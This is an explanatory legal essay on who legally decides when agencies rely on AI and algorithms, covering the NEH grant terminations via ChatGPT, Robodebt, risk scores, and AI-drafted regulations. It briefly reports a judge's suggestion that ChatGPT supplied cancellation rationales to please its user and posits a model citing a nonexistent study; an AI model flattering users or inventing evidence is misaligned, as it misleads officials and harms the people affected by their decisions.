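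The terminations began with presidential orders that told agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), among other themes, as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as low, medium, high or "not applicable". On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body inside the Executive Office of the President. Both were in their twenties and had no previous experience of government or of awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and had put some of the results under the heading "Craziest Grants".

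Fox then turned to the grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". For each one, he gave ChatGPT the short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with "Yes" or "No" and add an explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither man read the grant applications.

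ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes, an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome, and the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. Its answers on two projects about veterans are more informative. It answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and "No" for a programme on war literature for veterans and others in West Texas, with the explanation that the programme "focuses on veterans". The main difference between the two projects was the ethnicity of the people involved.

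Fox pasted the explanations into his termination lists as the "DEI Rationale" and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair. He did not tell McDonald that ChatGPT had written the explanations. McDonald replied on 1 April that there was no justification for cancelling a project if its rationale showed no DEI component. But he added in the same email that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh later testified that he and Fox had both rejected McDonald's recommendation.

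Fox sent the notices from an email account outside NEH. They ended with McDonald's typed signature, which he said he had not typed. DOGE's lists had marked 1,057 of the grants as related to DEI. The others were canceled because NEH had awarded them under President Biden. Only about 40 grants from those years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

### Why the judge found that the chair had not decided

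The government maintained that McDonald had made the decision, and he testified that he "was the final decider". This position has some merit, because he had seen the list, objected to parts of it and then let the letters go out in his name. The presidential orders also left terminations to the heads of agencies and gave DOGE only an advisory role. An official who reluctantly gives way to pressure, as officials often do, has still made a decision.

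McMahon rejected this account because McDonald had no power to say no. DOGE controlled the list and added grants to it just before the terminations. When McDonald asked DOGE to spare some grants, it refused. Shortly before the notices went out, Fox wrote to McDonald that "we" would carry out the plans that week, and that DOGE would "prefer that you remain on our side". McMahon took this to mean that the terminations would go ahead with or without McDonald. Two other NEH officials wrote to recipients at the time that DOGE had cancelled their awards, and one added that "this was not an agency decision".

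McDonald's inability to explain the choices is the most useful evidence for disputes about AI. He said he had no idea why NEH had kept a grant to add 200 entries on the Revolutionary era to an online encyclopedia of Virginia but terminated other grants that touched on inclusiveness. NEH also terminated a grant for Holocaust education at a Catholic university, though McDonald had not chosen it for termination and thought it was neither DEI nor wasteful. McMahon concluded that someone who cannot explain why some grants survived and others did not has no meaningful authority over them.

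A claimant can use this test without knowing how a model works. It needs care, because the head of any large agency would fail it for most of the decisions made in her name. The Commissioner of Benefits could not explain why a regional office refused the warehouse worker with the injured back, but that is not a problem if a caseworker with lawful authority can. At NEH, nobody who held the power knew the reasons, and the two men who made the choices had taken many of their reasons from a program they did not understand.

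How often an official accepts advice is a much weaker test of who made the decision. Past NEH chairs had accepted more than 90% of the council's recommendations, and McMahon did not suggest that this meant the council was running the agency. Those chairs trusted the expert panels but could have rejected the recommendations. Justice Kagan made a similar point in *Consumers' Research* about the FCC, which hardly ever changed its fund administrator's figures but always could have.

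McMahon decided all this without a trial because, she held, no reasonable factfinder could disagree. That may be the part of her reasoning most vulnerable to challenge, since McDonald had sworn to the opposite. She answered that a court need not credit testimony that a witness's own documents contradict so thoroughly. The email of 1 April makes that answer persuasive, and without it the case would probably have needed a trial.

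The plaintiffs also had to fight for the evidence. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT or showed how anyone had chosen the grants. In December 2025 the court ordered it to supplement the record and allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence, and about 3,700 more documents followed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, reports that McMahon had to repeat her demand in February, adding that she was "quite tired of your discovery disputes". A claimant with one refused benefit and no lawyer would be unlikely to obtain such evidence. He would have a letter signed by the Commissioner and little reason to suspect that a program had been involved.

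### Whose classifications they were

The plaintiffs also argued that the terminations discriminated by viewpoint, race, religion and sex. The government replied that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's work. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's old catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and to lawyers blaming a chatbot for the invented cases in their briefs.

She held that once officials act on labels produced by an AI system, the labels count as "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and copied the answers into its lists word for word. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could point to any grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's answer. He had also done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race.

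McMahon's holding resembles Sales's proposal that courts should treat the will of the computer as the will of the authority, but it is narrower. For Sales, installing the system is enough. McMahon's holding depends on adoption, which was easy to prove here because Fox had pasted the text into a spreadsheet. What counts as adoption is less clear when a program sends refusals that no official sees. A judge would probably say that an agency adopts whatever it lets its system send, but McMahon did not have to decide that.

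She also suggested that ChatGPT might have guessed from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please the user. This is plausible, since language models tend to agree with their users. But her opinion cites no expert evidence for it, and ChatGPT answered "No" for some grants. The vagueness of the question may explain most of the results, since almost anything in the humanities relates "at all" to some group of people.

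McMahon held that the terminations were ultra vires because Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants. She did not hold that asking ChatGPT was itself an unlawful delegation. If Fox had read all the descriptions himself without using ChatGPT, he would still have had no authority, and that part of the case would have come out the same way. In that part of her reasoning, the use of ChatGPT mainly helps to show that DOGE, not the chair, made the choices.

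### If the chair had typed the prompt himself

If McDonald had asked ChatGPT the same question about the same descriptions, copied the answers and signed the letters, the constitutional holdings would be almost unchanged, because they concern the grounds for the terminations. An official who cancels a grant because it is about Jewish women discriminates, whether that official is McDonald or Fox, and the rule on adopted classifications would prevent McDonald from blaming the software.

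If the chair had made the decision himself, the finding that the wrong people had decided would no longer apply, but the plaintiffs could still argue that he had exceeded his powers. McMahon read the statute as giving no one authority to cancel awarded grants wholesale on ideological grounds. It lets the chair respond to a recipient who fails to carry out the purposes of a grant, and it tells NEH to support work that reflects the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. The government could respond by citing a federal regulation that allows an agency to end a grant that no longer serves its priorities, "to the extent authorized by law". McMahon emphasised that DOGE had no power at all, rather than a power it had misread. The chair does have powers over grants, so a dispute about how far they reach would look more like an ordinary disagreement over a statute,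 which is harder to win in the narrow type of lawsuit the plaintiffs had brought.

They might also say that ChatGPT, rather than McDonald, made the decision. McMahon's holding on adoption could work against them. If ChatGPT's answers are the government's own, then arguably the chair kept his power and just used it badly. But she limited that holding to constitutional purposes, and there is a good reason not to extend it to delegation. The holding stops the government from escaping responsibility for an output, whereas the delegation rules test whether an official did the job the law gave him. A chair who copied a thousand answers without reading any of the applications could be fully responsible for the results and still not have done that job.

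In the real case, McMahon declared the terminations without legal effect and ordered the government to withdraw the notices. She did not order it to pay the grants, and the Authors Guild (2026) said on the day of the ruling that recipients might need a separate suit in the Court of Federal Claims to get the money. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, so the appeals court could still change any of these holdings. ACLS, the federation of scholarly societies that gave the case its name, told recipients to keep filing their reinstatement papers because the ruling still bound the government during the appeal.

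### Hearing the evidence and relying on a score

Long before software existed, American courts were asking who had really made a decision. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum prices that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute required a full hearing, but the agents alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence. Chief Justice Hughes held that the order was invalid if this was true, because "the one who decides must hear".

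He did not mean it literally, since an examiner may take the evidence and subordinates may sift and summarise it, so long as the official who decides considers the evidence that justifies the result. On that reading, a program that summarises a claimant's medical file does roughly what a clerk did in 1936. But a program that supplies only a score, such as 0.83, gives the caseworker a conclusion without any of the evidence for it.

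*Morgan* proved hard to enforce. When the Secretary later testified, he said he had dipped into the enormous record from time to time to get its drift. In 1941, in another round of the same dispute, the Supreme Court said he should not have been questioned about this. Courts now refuse to examine how an official reached a decision unless there is strong evidence of bad faith or the agency's record is plainly incomplete, as NEH's was. Software may partly solve this problem, since many systems log when a user opens a file and when she approves the result. If the log shows that a caseworker approved a refusal four seconds after the score appeared and never opened the medical reports, a judge does not need to question her about how she decided.

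The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of risk scores in sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked the car to a shooting. A report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him as high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a method that the company kept secret, and that the scores described people like him rather than him individually.

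The court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider a score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must point to other factors that support the sentence. It also required reports that include a score to carry written warnings, for example that the score is based on data about groups. The court accepted the sentencing judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

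This test is weak because it depends on a counterfactual, and the main witness is the person whose conduct is in question. A judge who has just read "high risk" may sincerely believe that it made no difference to him, but he has no way of checking.

The EU's Court of Justice looked instead at how lenders behaved, in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency. A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score for her. When she asked how it had worked out the score, SCHUFA answered that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that the score itself counted as a decision based solely on automated processing under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, lenders refused almost every consumer loan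 application when the score was low enough.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, the woman could have asked only the bank for an explanation, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores. A benefits claimant is in the same position when the agency bought its model from a vendor. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a European claimant might be able to treat the vendor's score as the decision, even though a caseworker signed the letter. But the case was about data protection and does not settle whether a public body had the power to decide that way.

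The two courts would need different evidence about the warehouse worker. Under *Loomis*, the court would need to know from his caseworker whether she would have refused him without the score. Under SCHUFA, it would need to know how many people with scores above the cut-off still got the benefit. If only two in a hundred did, the score is probably the decision, but a very accurate score and a very careful caseworker would also agree nearly all the time.

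### How often people depart from the advice

To tell whether officials agree with advice or defer to it, researchers need to know what the officials would have decided without it. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares decisions made with and without advice in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of 1,891 criminal cases, the court gave the judge a risk assessment with a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. In the rest, the researchers calculated the recommendation, but the judge did not see it.

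The judge's decisions matched the program's recommendations about 70% of the time when the judge could not see them and about 76% of the time when the judge could. Seeing the recommendations raised agreement by about six percentage points, and it did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. The 76% figure alone would overstate the program's influence, and on this evidence the judge was still making the decisions.

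Other people resist advice much less, at least when it comes from a chatbot. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 had taken a course on using AI that included checking its output.

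*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports a larger test on members of the public. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it was right. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. People who consulted it accepted its wrong answers about four times in five. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they had done helped, but their accuracy still depended on whether the chatbot was right.

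These results don't establish a single rate of deference. The bail judge was an experienced official who received a narrow recommendation and already had his own view of what mattered. The people in the puzzle experiments had little at stake and read fluent explanations of the answers. None of the three studies tested a caseworker handling many disability claims. She would probably defer more than the judge and less than the puzzle-solvers, but closer to the puzzle-solvers if she read a persuasive paragraph before opening the file.

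For a court, the studies weaken the argument that a trained human who can overrule the system must be exercising judgment, since the doctors had both the training and the power. The studies also suggest how an agency could provide better evidence that its staff really decide. It could have them assess a random sample of claims without seeing the score, as the Dane County trial did, and compare the results with decisions made with the score. If the agency has never tried such a comparison, its statement that a human makes every decision mostly describes office procedure.

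### Regulations drafted by a chatbot

A similar problem arises when an agency makes rules for everyone. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported, in *Government by AI?*, that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft its regulations, which cover areas including aircraft, pipelines and freight trains. According to the report, the department wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel reportedly said that the rules did not have to be perfect, only "good enough". The department had already used Gemini on an unpublished aviation rule.

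American law requires a reasoned decision by the official or agency that holds the power, but no statute requires a person to write the first draft. Cabinet secretaries have never written their own regulations, and *Morgan* lets subordinates do the preparatory work. Under the APA, an agency normally has to publish its proposal, consider the public's comments and explain the final rule. The Supreme Court's leading case on that explanation, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), requires the agency to examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice. An agency acts unlawfully if it ignores an important part of the problem.

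Suppose the department wants to let freight railways inspect their brakes less often. An official asks a language model to draft the rule, and it returns forty competent-looking pages whose safety section cites a study that does not exist. This is the easy case, because somebody opposed to the rule will look for the study, and an explanation that rests on invented evidence fails under *State Farm*.

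The harder case is a draft in which every citation is real. The official chose the new interval because the railways asked for it, and the model supplied a respectable argument about maintenance costs. If he reads the argument, checks it and is persuaded, it can become his reason, just as it could if a junior lawyer had written it. If he never thinks about it, the published explanation isn't the reason for the rule. In a 2019 case about the census, the Supreme Court said that agencies must give "genuine justifications for important decisions", a passage that McMahon quoted in her 2026 ruling to explain why the government had needed to complete its record. Agencies could invent reasons before chatbots, but it took work, and sometimes the official who tried found no good argument and changed his mind. A language model removes most of that work. In the "DEI rationales", ChatGPT produced a reason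 even for the plastics industry.

Public comments on a proposed rule raise the same issue. A popular or hated proposal can attract tens of thousands of them, and agencies have long used staff, contractors and software to sort them. They may also use language models. But suppose three engineers write that brakes wear faster in extreme cold, and the model files their comments under "general safety concerns". If nobody at the department learns of the objection, the department can't answer it, and a court may set the rule aside because the department overlooked an important part of the problem. The human author does not have to read every comment, but someone responsible for the rule has to know what the serious objections are and why the department rejected them.

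Challengers will usually have to work from the published text, where invented sources and unanswered objections are visible. It is unclear whether they can also get the prompts. McMahon applied the standard definition of an agency's record, which covers everything that its decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly". That seems to include a chatbot's analysis that persuaded an official. Government lawyers will probably answer that prompts and early drafts are internal deliberations, which agencies can normally keep out of the record. If they win, a court may never see that the reasons came after the decision.

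## Whether the system's output stays within the statute

Suppose Congress validly gave the Commissioner of Benefits her power, a statute lets software decide claims, and she keeps firm control of the vendor. A refusal can still be ultra vires if the program applies a different test from the one Congress wrote. The program may contain a rule that departs from the statute, use a factor the statute excludes, omit a factor it requires, or treat a score as final where the law calls for judgment. Caseworkers make these mistakes too, but only in their own files, while a program repeats its mistake in every case until somebody stops it. In Australia's best-known example, that took more than four years.

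### Robodebt and the income test

Australian social security law required Centrelink, the federal benefits office, to apply its income test one fortnight at a time. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and someone with irregular work could be entitled to a different amount each time. The automated scheme that Australians came to call Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used a coarser measure. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the ruling that approved a class action settlement, described the steps:

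1. The system took a person's employment income from tax office records and spread it evenly over the fortnights under review.
2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the comparison indicated an overpayment, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update the figures, sometimes for work done years earlier.
4. If the person did not reply, or could not produce enough payslips or bank statements, the system treated the average as real income and sent a debt notice.
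5. The government could then take the money from tax refunds or bank accounts and add a penalty.

Suppose that in 2016–17 a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lost her job, and spent the other 13 fortnights on Newstart Allowance, which was then the main unemployment payment. Averaging her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported earning nothing.

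Under the income test of that year, the first A$104 of fortnightly income had no effect. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar between A$104 and A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. On an income of A$1,000, the reduction is

0.50 × (254 − 104) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 254) = 75.00 + 447.60 = A$522.60 a fortnight.

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$6,793.80, and a 10% penalty would raise it to A$7,473.18. A single person without children received roughly A$530 a fortnight, so the government would demand back nearly everything it had paid her, even though she owed nothing.

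Averaging could also err in the other direction. A man who stayed on the benefit and earned nothing in one fortnight and A$200 in the next should have lost A$48 in the second. His average of A$100 is below the free amount, so averaging would miss the overpayment. The method applied a different test from the statute's, and it was reliably right only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits do not have. Students are one example because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as Peter Whiteford, an expert for the later public inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

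Deanna Amato's test case ended the practice. Centrelink had averaged her income for the 2012 financial year over 26 fortnights, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. The agency claimed about A$2,900 from her, then cut the debt to A$1.48 while the case was pending, according to a news story copied in the AI Incident Database. The government conceded the case on 27 November 2019. Justice Davies's orders, which both sides had agreed to, recorded that there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight. The government also accepted that the penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were unlawful. It paid her A$92 in interest, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her.

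Because the government conceded, no court heard full argument on averaging. In June 2021 Murphy made declarations, also by consent, that extended the result to the whole class. Under these declarations, a debt decision was invalid if the government relied solely on averaged tax data and had no other evidence that the person earned a constant amount. Officials would have such evidence if, for example, a clerk's payslips showed the same wage all year. The declarations are therefore narrower than the common summary that averaging is illegal.

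Some people had answered the letters with payslips, and officials had worked out their debts from those. Murphy thought their claims would probably fail, even though an automated letter had started the process. On that view, the government could use a data match as a reason to question someone, but it went beyond the statute when it treated a failure to answer as proof of a debt.

### Warnings and compensation

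Software can easily misstate a statute by accident. Huggins's *Addressing Disconnection* points out that code has a narrower vocabulary than legal prose and that programmers often lack legal training. Statutes can also change often, and Australia's Parliament amended its Social Security Act about once a month between 2013 and 2017. But accidental error doesn't explain Robodebt, because government lawyers had identified the legal problem before the scheme began.

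*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the account by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, of what happened to the legal advice on income averaging. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, a briefing to two ministers passed on the department's view that the law would have to change. But by early March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the scheme would not change how officials assessed income. By May 2017, the tribunal that heard benefit appeals had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions, but the government kept the scheme going.

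The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest. The first settlement added A$112 million, which largely made up for lost interest. When Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

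The inquiry then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two class members sought to reopen the settlement so that the class could sue for misfeasance in public office. An official commits this wrong by knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that an act is unlawful and likely to cause harm. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and Beach approved the agreement in June 2026. He set aside the orders approving the first settlement but left Murphy's declarations in place. No court has tried the misfeasance claim.

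Up to A$475 million of the new money is for compensation. People who had money taken for a debt based wholly on averaging can receive A$1,750 without providing evidence. People who can prove larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. The administrators expect to finish paying by the end of July 2028.

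The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is about the sum of both settlements and the A$1.763 billion in withdrawn debts. More than A$1 billion of those debts had never been collected, so the government's actual payments come to roughly A$1.4 billion, excluding its own costs.

### Factors the statute excludes

Robodebt used income, the right factor, but measured it over the wrong period. A system can also rely on a factor the legislature has ruled out. In *Whitman*, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not consider costs to industry when setting air quality standards, because Congress had told it to base them on public health. A benefits agency would make the same kind of mistake if its model refused claimants partly because their care would be expensive.

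A lawyer can read fixed code to check whether it uses a factor the statute excludes, but with a trained model the agency has to experiment. For example, it can change a warehouse worker's postcode, leave the rest of his file alone, and see whether his score changes. If it does, the model uses postcode. Even if the score stays the same, the model may still use the distance to his nearest clinic, which contains much of the same information.

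A vendor could defend postcode as evidence of incapacity, since people in some towns do heavier work and hurt their backs more often. This is reasonable as a point about prediction, and the law does not forbid every inference from group data. But a claimant could rely on the reasoning in *Amato*, where a yearly average was not evidence of what the applicant earned in a particular fortnight. Similarly, an average for the claimant's neighbourhood is weak evidence about his back. His argument is strongest when the agency has his medical file but gives more weight to his postcode.

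Predictions based on group data can also be wrong more often for some groups than for others. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) describes a study of a Flemish tool that predicts long-term unemployment. Job seekers born abroad were 2.6 times more likely than others to be wrongly labelled high risk. The legal importance of such an error depends on how officials use the label. It may help someone if it leads to an offer of voluntary training, but if it leads to compulsory programmes and penalties, officials may be imposing burdens because of where a person was born.

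### Factors the system leaves out

Arkansas's home-care algorithm shows how a system can miss something essential. The state's Medicaid programme pays for attendants who help severely disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Nurses used to assess each person and set the weekly hours by professional judgment. In January 2016 the state began using an algorithm to sort people into groups with fixed hours, based on the answers to a long questionnaire. Many people lost hours although their condition had not improved. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and several others sued.

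In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from using the algorithm on the claimants. State law required the department to give public notice of a new rule and let people comment. The department had announced changes to the programme, but its notice had not mentioned the new method of setting hours, and the court thought the claimants were likely to show that the department had not met this requirement. A trial judge made the ban permanent in 2018.

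The case matters because the courts treated the algorithm as a rule. The algorithm determined how much care people received, so the department could not present it as an internal tool. On Justice Scalia's account of agency power in *Arlington*, an agency that skips the required rulemaking procedure exceeds its authority just as much as one that regulates the wrong subject.

The lawsuits also revealed mistakes in the software. The Verge reported in 2018 that a vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes-related problems, and that the program had mishandled cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds of people. Public comment might not have caught these errors, because a notice would have described the method and the errors were in the vendor's implementation. The *Ledgerwood* ruling was not based on these errors, and it left the state free to adopt another algorithm through notice and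 comment.

An agency can also leave out a required factor before anyone writes code, by choosing a tool that does not measure it. In 2021 the agency that runs Australia's disability insurance scheme planned to replace caseworkers' evaluations with scores from standard assessments of functioning. It would also have used the scores to assign each person one of 400 template budgets. According to *The Automated Welfare State*, one danger was that the assessments would not adequately reflect the legislative test. Critics also feared that decisions would no longer take account of what a person's own doctors knew. The agency shelved the plan that July.

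### When "must" became "may"

Code that correctly applies a statute can become unlawful if the statute changes and the code isn't updated. Australian job seekers have to do tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs, and the government penalises repeated failures. The last penalty is cancellation, which costs them at least four weeks of payments and makes them reapply. Until April 2022, the statute required the Secretary of the employment department to cancel the payment of anyone who reached that point without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for example for someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

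The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about federal agencies, found in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that nobody had changed the software to account for the new discretion. An official still decided whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse, but if the official recorded that there was none, the system cancelled the payment at once. The department's policy staff had assumed that its lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers had assumed that the policy staff understood the discretion.

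The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counted 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, between April 2022 and July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but 16% of the people using the employment service.

The cancellations are a warning for agencies that rely on a human in the loop. An official took part in every one of these cases, but she considered only the excuse, and nobody considered whether to cancel. A deeming clause in Australian law treats the program's decisions as the Secretary's own, but it only determines whose decision it was and cannot replace the missing judgment.

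The finding is the Ombudsman's opinion, and no court has ruled on it. According to the office's own guidance, courts have not settled whether a human must exercise every discretionary power. That question hardly matters in these cases, because neither the officials nor the program took the job seeker's circumstances into account.

By December 2025, 604 people had received about A$873,000 in total, or roughly A$1,445 each on average. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called the process unfair because people had to find old records to support further claims for losses that the government had caused. In August 2026 Duggan, the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, kept this kind of cancellation on hold until safeguards were in place, including human involvement where the law requires it (*Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*).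 Two other kinds of decision resumed on 26 October, and the department expects the rest to follow in early 2027.

### Fettering by score

The job seekers' case was extreme because the system had no place for discretion. More often, an agency has discretion and adopts a policy for using it. The leading British case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The government could pay grants towards industrial equipment, but the ministry refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The ministry listened to the company but did not change its mind, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the company. Lord Reid held that a ministry with a large number of applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, if it is "always willing to listen to anyone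 with something new to say".

Suppose the Commissioner "may" pay an emergency grant to a claimant in hardship. A program estimates the chance that the claimant can manage without it and refuses anyone above 0.80. As a starting point, this cut-off is no worse than the £25 limit. The warehouse worker scores 0.83 and writes back that his landlord has just begun to evict him. If the program has no field for evictions and no official reads the letter, nobody is willing to listen, and the cut-off fetters the Commissioner's discretion. Rerunning the program would not cure this, because it would produce the same 0.83.

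The law is less clear when an official reads every letter but never departs from the score. *British Oxygen* suggests that refusing every applicant does not by itself prove fettering. The agency would be wise to keep notes showing that somebody considered the new information. A language model could read the letters too, but whether that counts as listening is as unsettled as whether software can exercise discretion at all.

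Software can restrict officials' discretion even without a cut-off. *The Automated Welfare State* reports that a welfare program in Ontario made caseworkers fit people into preset menu options, and that they developed complicated workarounds to recover their discretion. It also compares tools that sort unemployed people by risk. Caseworkers in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia keep the final say, while those in Australia have little scope to override the result.

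The worker's disability claim raises a more basic objection, because the Commissioner "shall" pay anyone whose condition prevents substantial work. She has no discretion to refuse an eligible claimant, so she cannot adopt a policy of refusing some of them. If the model's estimates are accurate, 17 of every 100 claimants who score 0.83 are eligible. A fixed cut-off at 0.80 refuses all 100, although the statute entitles those 17 to payment and their medical files might identify them.

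American courts accept some fixed rules even in disability cases. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a published table that the Social Security agency used to decide whether suitable jobs existed for someone of a claimant's age, education, experience and physical capacity. The Court accepted the table because the availability of jobs in the national economy does not vary from one claimant to another. Officials still had to assess each claimant's own abilities, and could not rely on the table for someone it did not describe accurately. The agency had also adopted the table through public rulemaking. A score that estimates a claimant's own incapacity automates the individual assessment that the table left to officials, and most agencies have given the public no chance to comment on such a score.

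### Agency readings in code after *Loper Bright*

Someone has to decide what "substantial work" means before a program can test for it. Suppose the agency reads it as 20 hours a week, and its programmers write that number into the code. Since *Loper Bright*, a court no longer has to accept that reading just because it is reasonable. If the judge thinks 15 hours is the better reading, every refusal that depended on the 20-hour threshold applied the wrong test.

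Agencies keep more freedom when Congress delegates a definition to them. If the statute says "substantial work, as defined by the Commissioner", the court checks only that the Commissioner stayed within the bounds of the delegation and reasoned properly. Courts also still defer to agencies on facts, so an agency will want to describe its model's output as a finding of fact about the claimant's back, while the claimant will argue that the output depends on an interpretation of the statute. The claimant is plainly right about the 20-hour rule, but both may be right about a trained model, because it learned to recognise incapacity and how much incapacity is enough in the same training process.

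Courts may still give weight to an agency's reading, especially if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept to it. How much weight they give it depends largely on how thorough and persuasive the agency's reasoning is. Courts could give weight to the 20-hour rule if officials explained the number in a memorandum. A reading that exists only in a model's parameters has no reasoning for a judge to consider, and it may change with the next update. An agency would do better to settle the statute's meaning in writing and then test whether the model follows it.

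Australian agencies have long had to work without this kind of deference. Under the Australian constitution, only courts can conclusively determine what a statute means, and Huggins concludes that officials should build into their systems the reading a court would adopt. But a court will not give advice while the agency is designing the system. It rules only once there is a real dispute about somebody's rights, and by then the program may have decided thousands of cases.

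### Searching for ultra vires rules with AI

Some groups now use AI to look for regulations that exceed their statutes. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, runs the Nondelegation Project, a database covering the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US agency rules, which fills more than 190,000 pages. *Navigating the Web of Agency Authority with AI*, by the database's makers, McLaughlin and Scacchi, describes how it works. For each part of the code, a language model lists the statutes that the agency cited as its authority and classifies each as a specific instruction or a general grant of power. It then labels the regulation as directly mandated by the statute, authorised but not mandated, related but not clearly mandated or authorised, or unrelated.

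The makers tested several models and chose Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was 94% accurate and cheap. If that rate holds for all of the roughly 56,000 delegations in the database, more than 3,000 entries are wrong. The project classifies 37% of the delegations as general, but this share depends on how one counts. One tax provision on low-income housing accounts for 11,110 citations classified as specific. If those are among the 56,000, excluding them would raise the general share to about 46%.

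DOGE, whose staff had used ChatGPT on the humanities grants, also built an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the tool was meant to compare about 200,000 federal regulations with the statutes and pick out those the law no longer required. DOGE estimated in an internal presentation that half of the regulations could be eliminated. The housing department had already used the tool on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. A White House spokesman told the paper that no single plan had been approved.

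Housing staff found errors by checking the results against the law they administered. One employee told the Post that in several places the tool had indicated that the drafters of a regulation misunderstood the statute, when their wording was correct. Wired had reported in April that staff at the department had to justify their objections to an AI tool's recommendations. That arrangement depends on enough experts having enough time to object, and mistakes that nobody notices remain in the recommendations.

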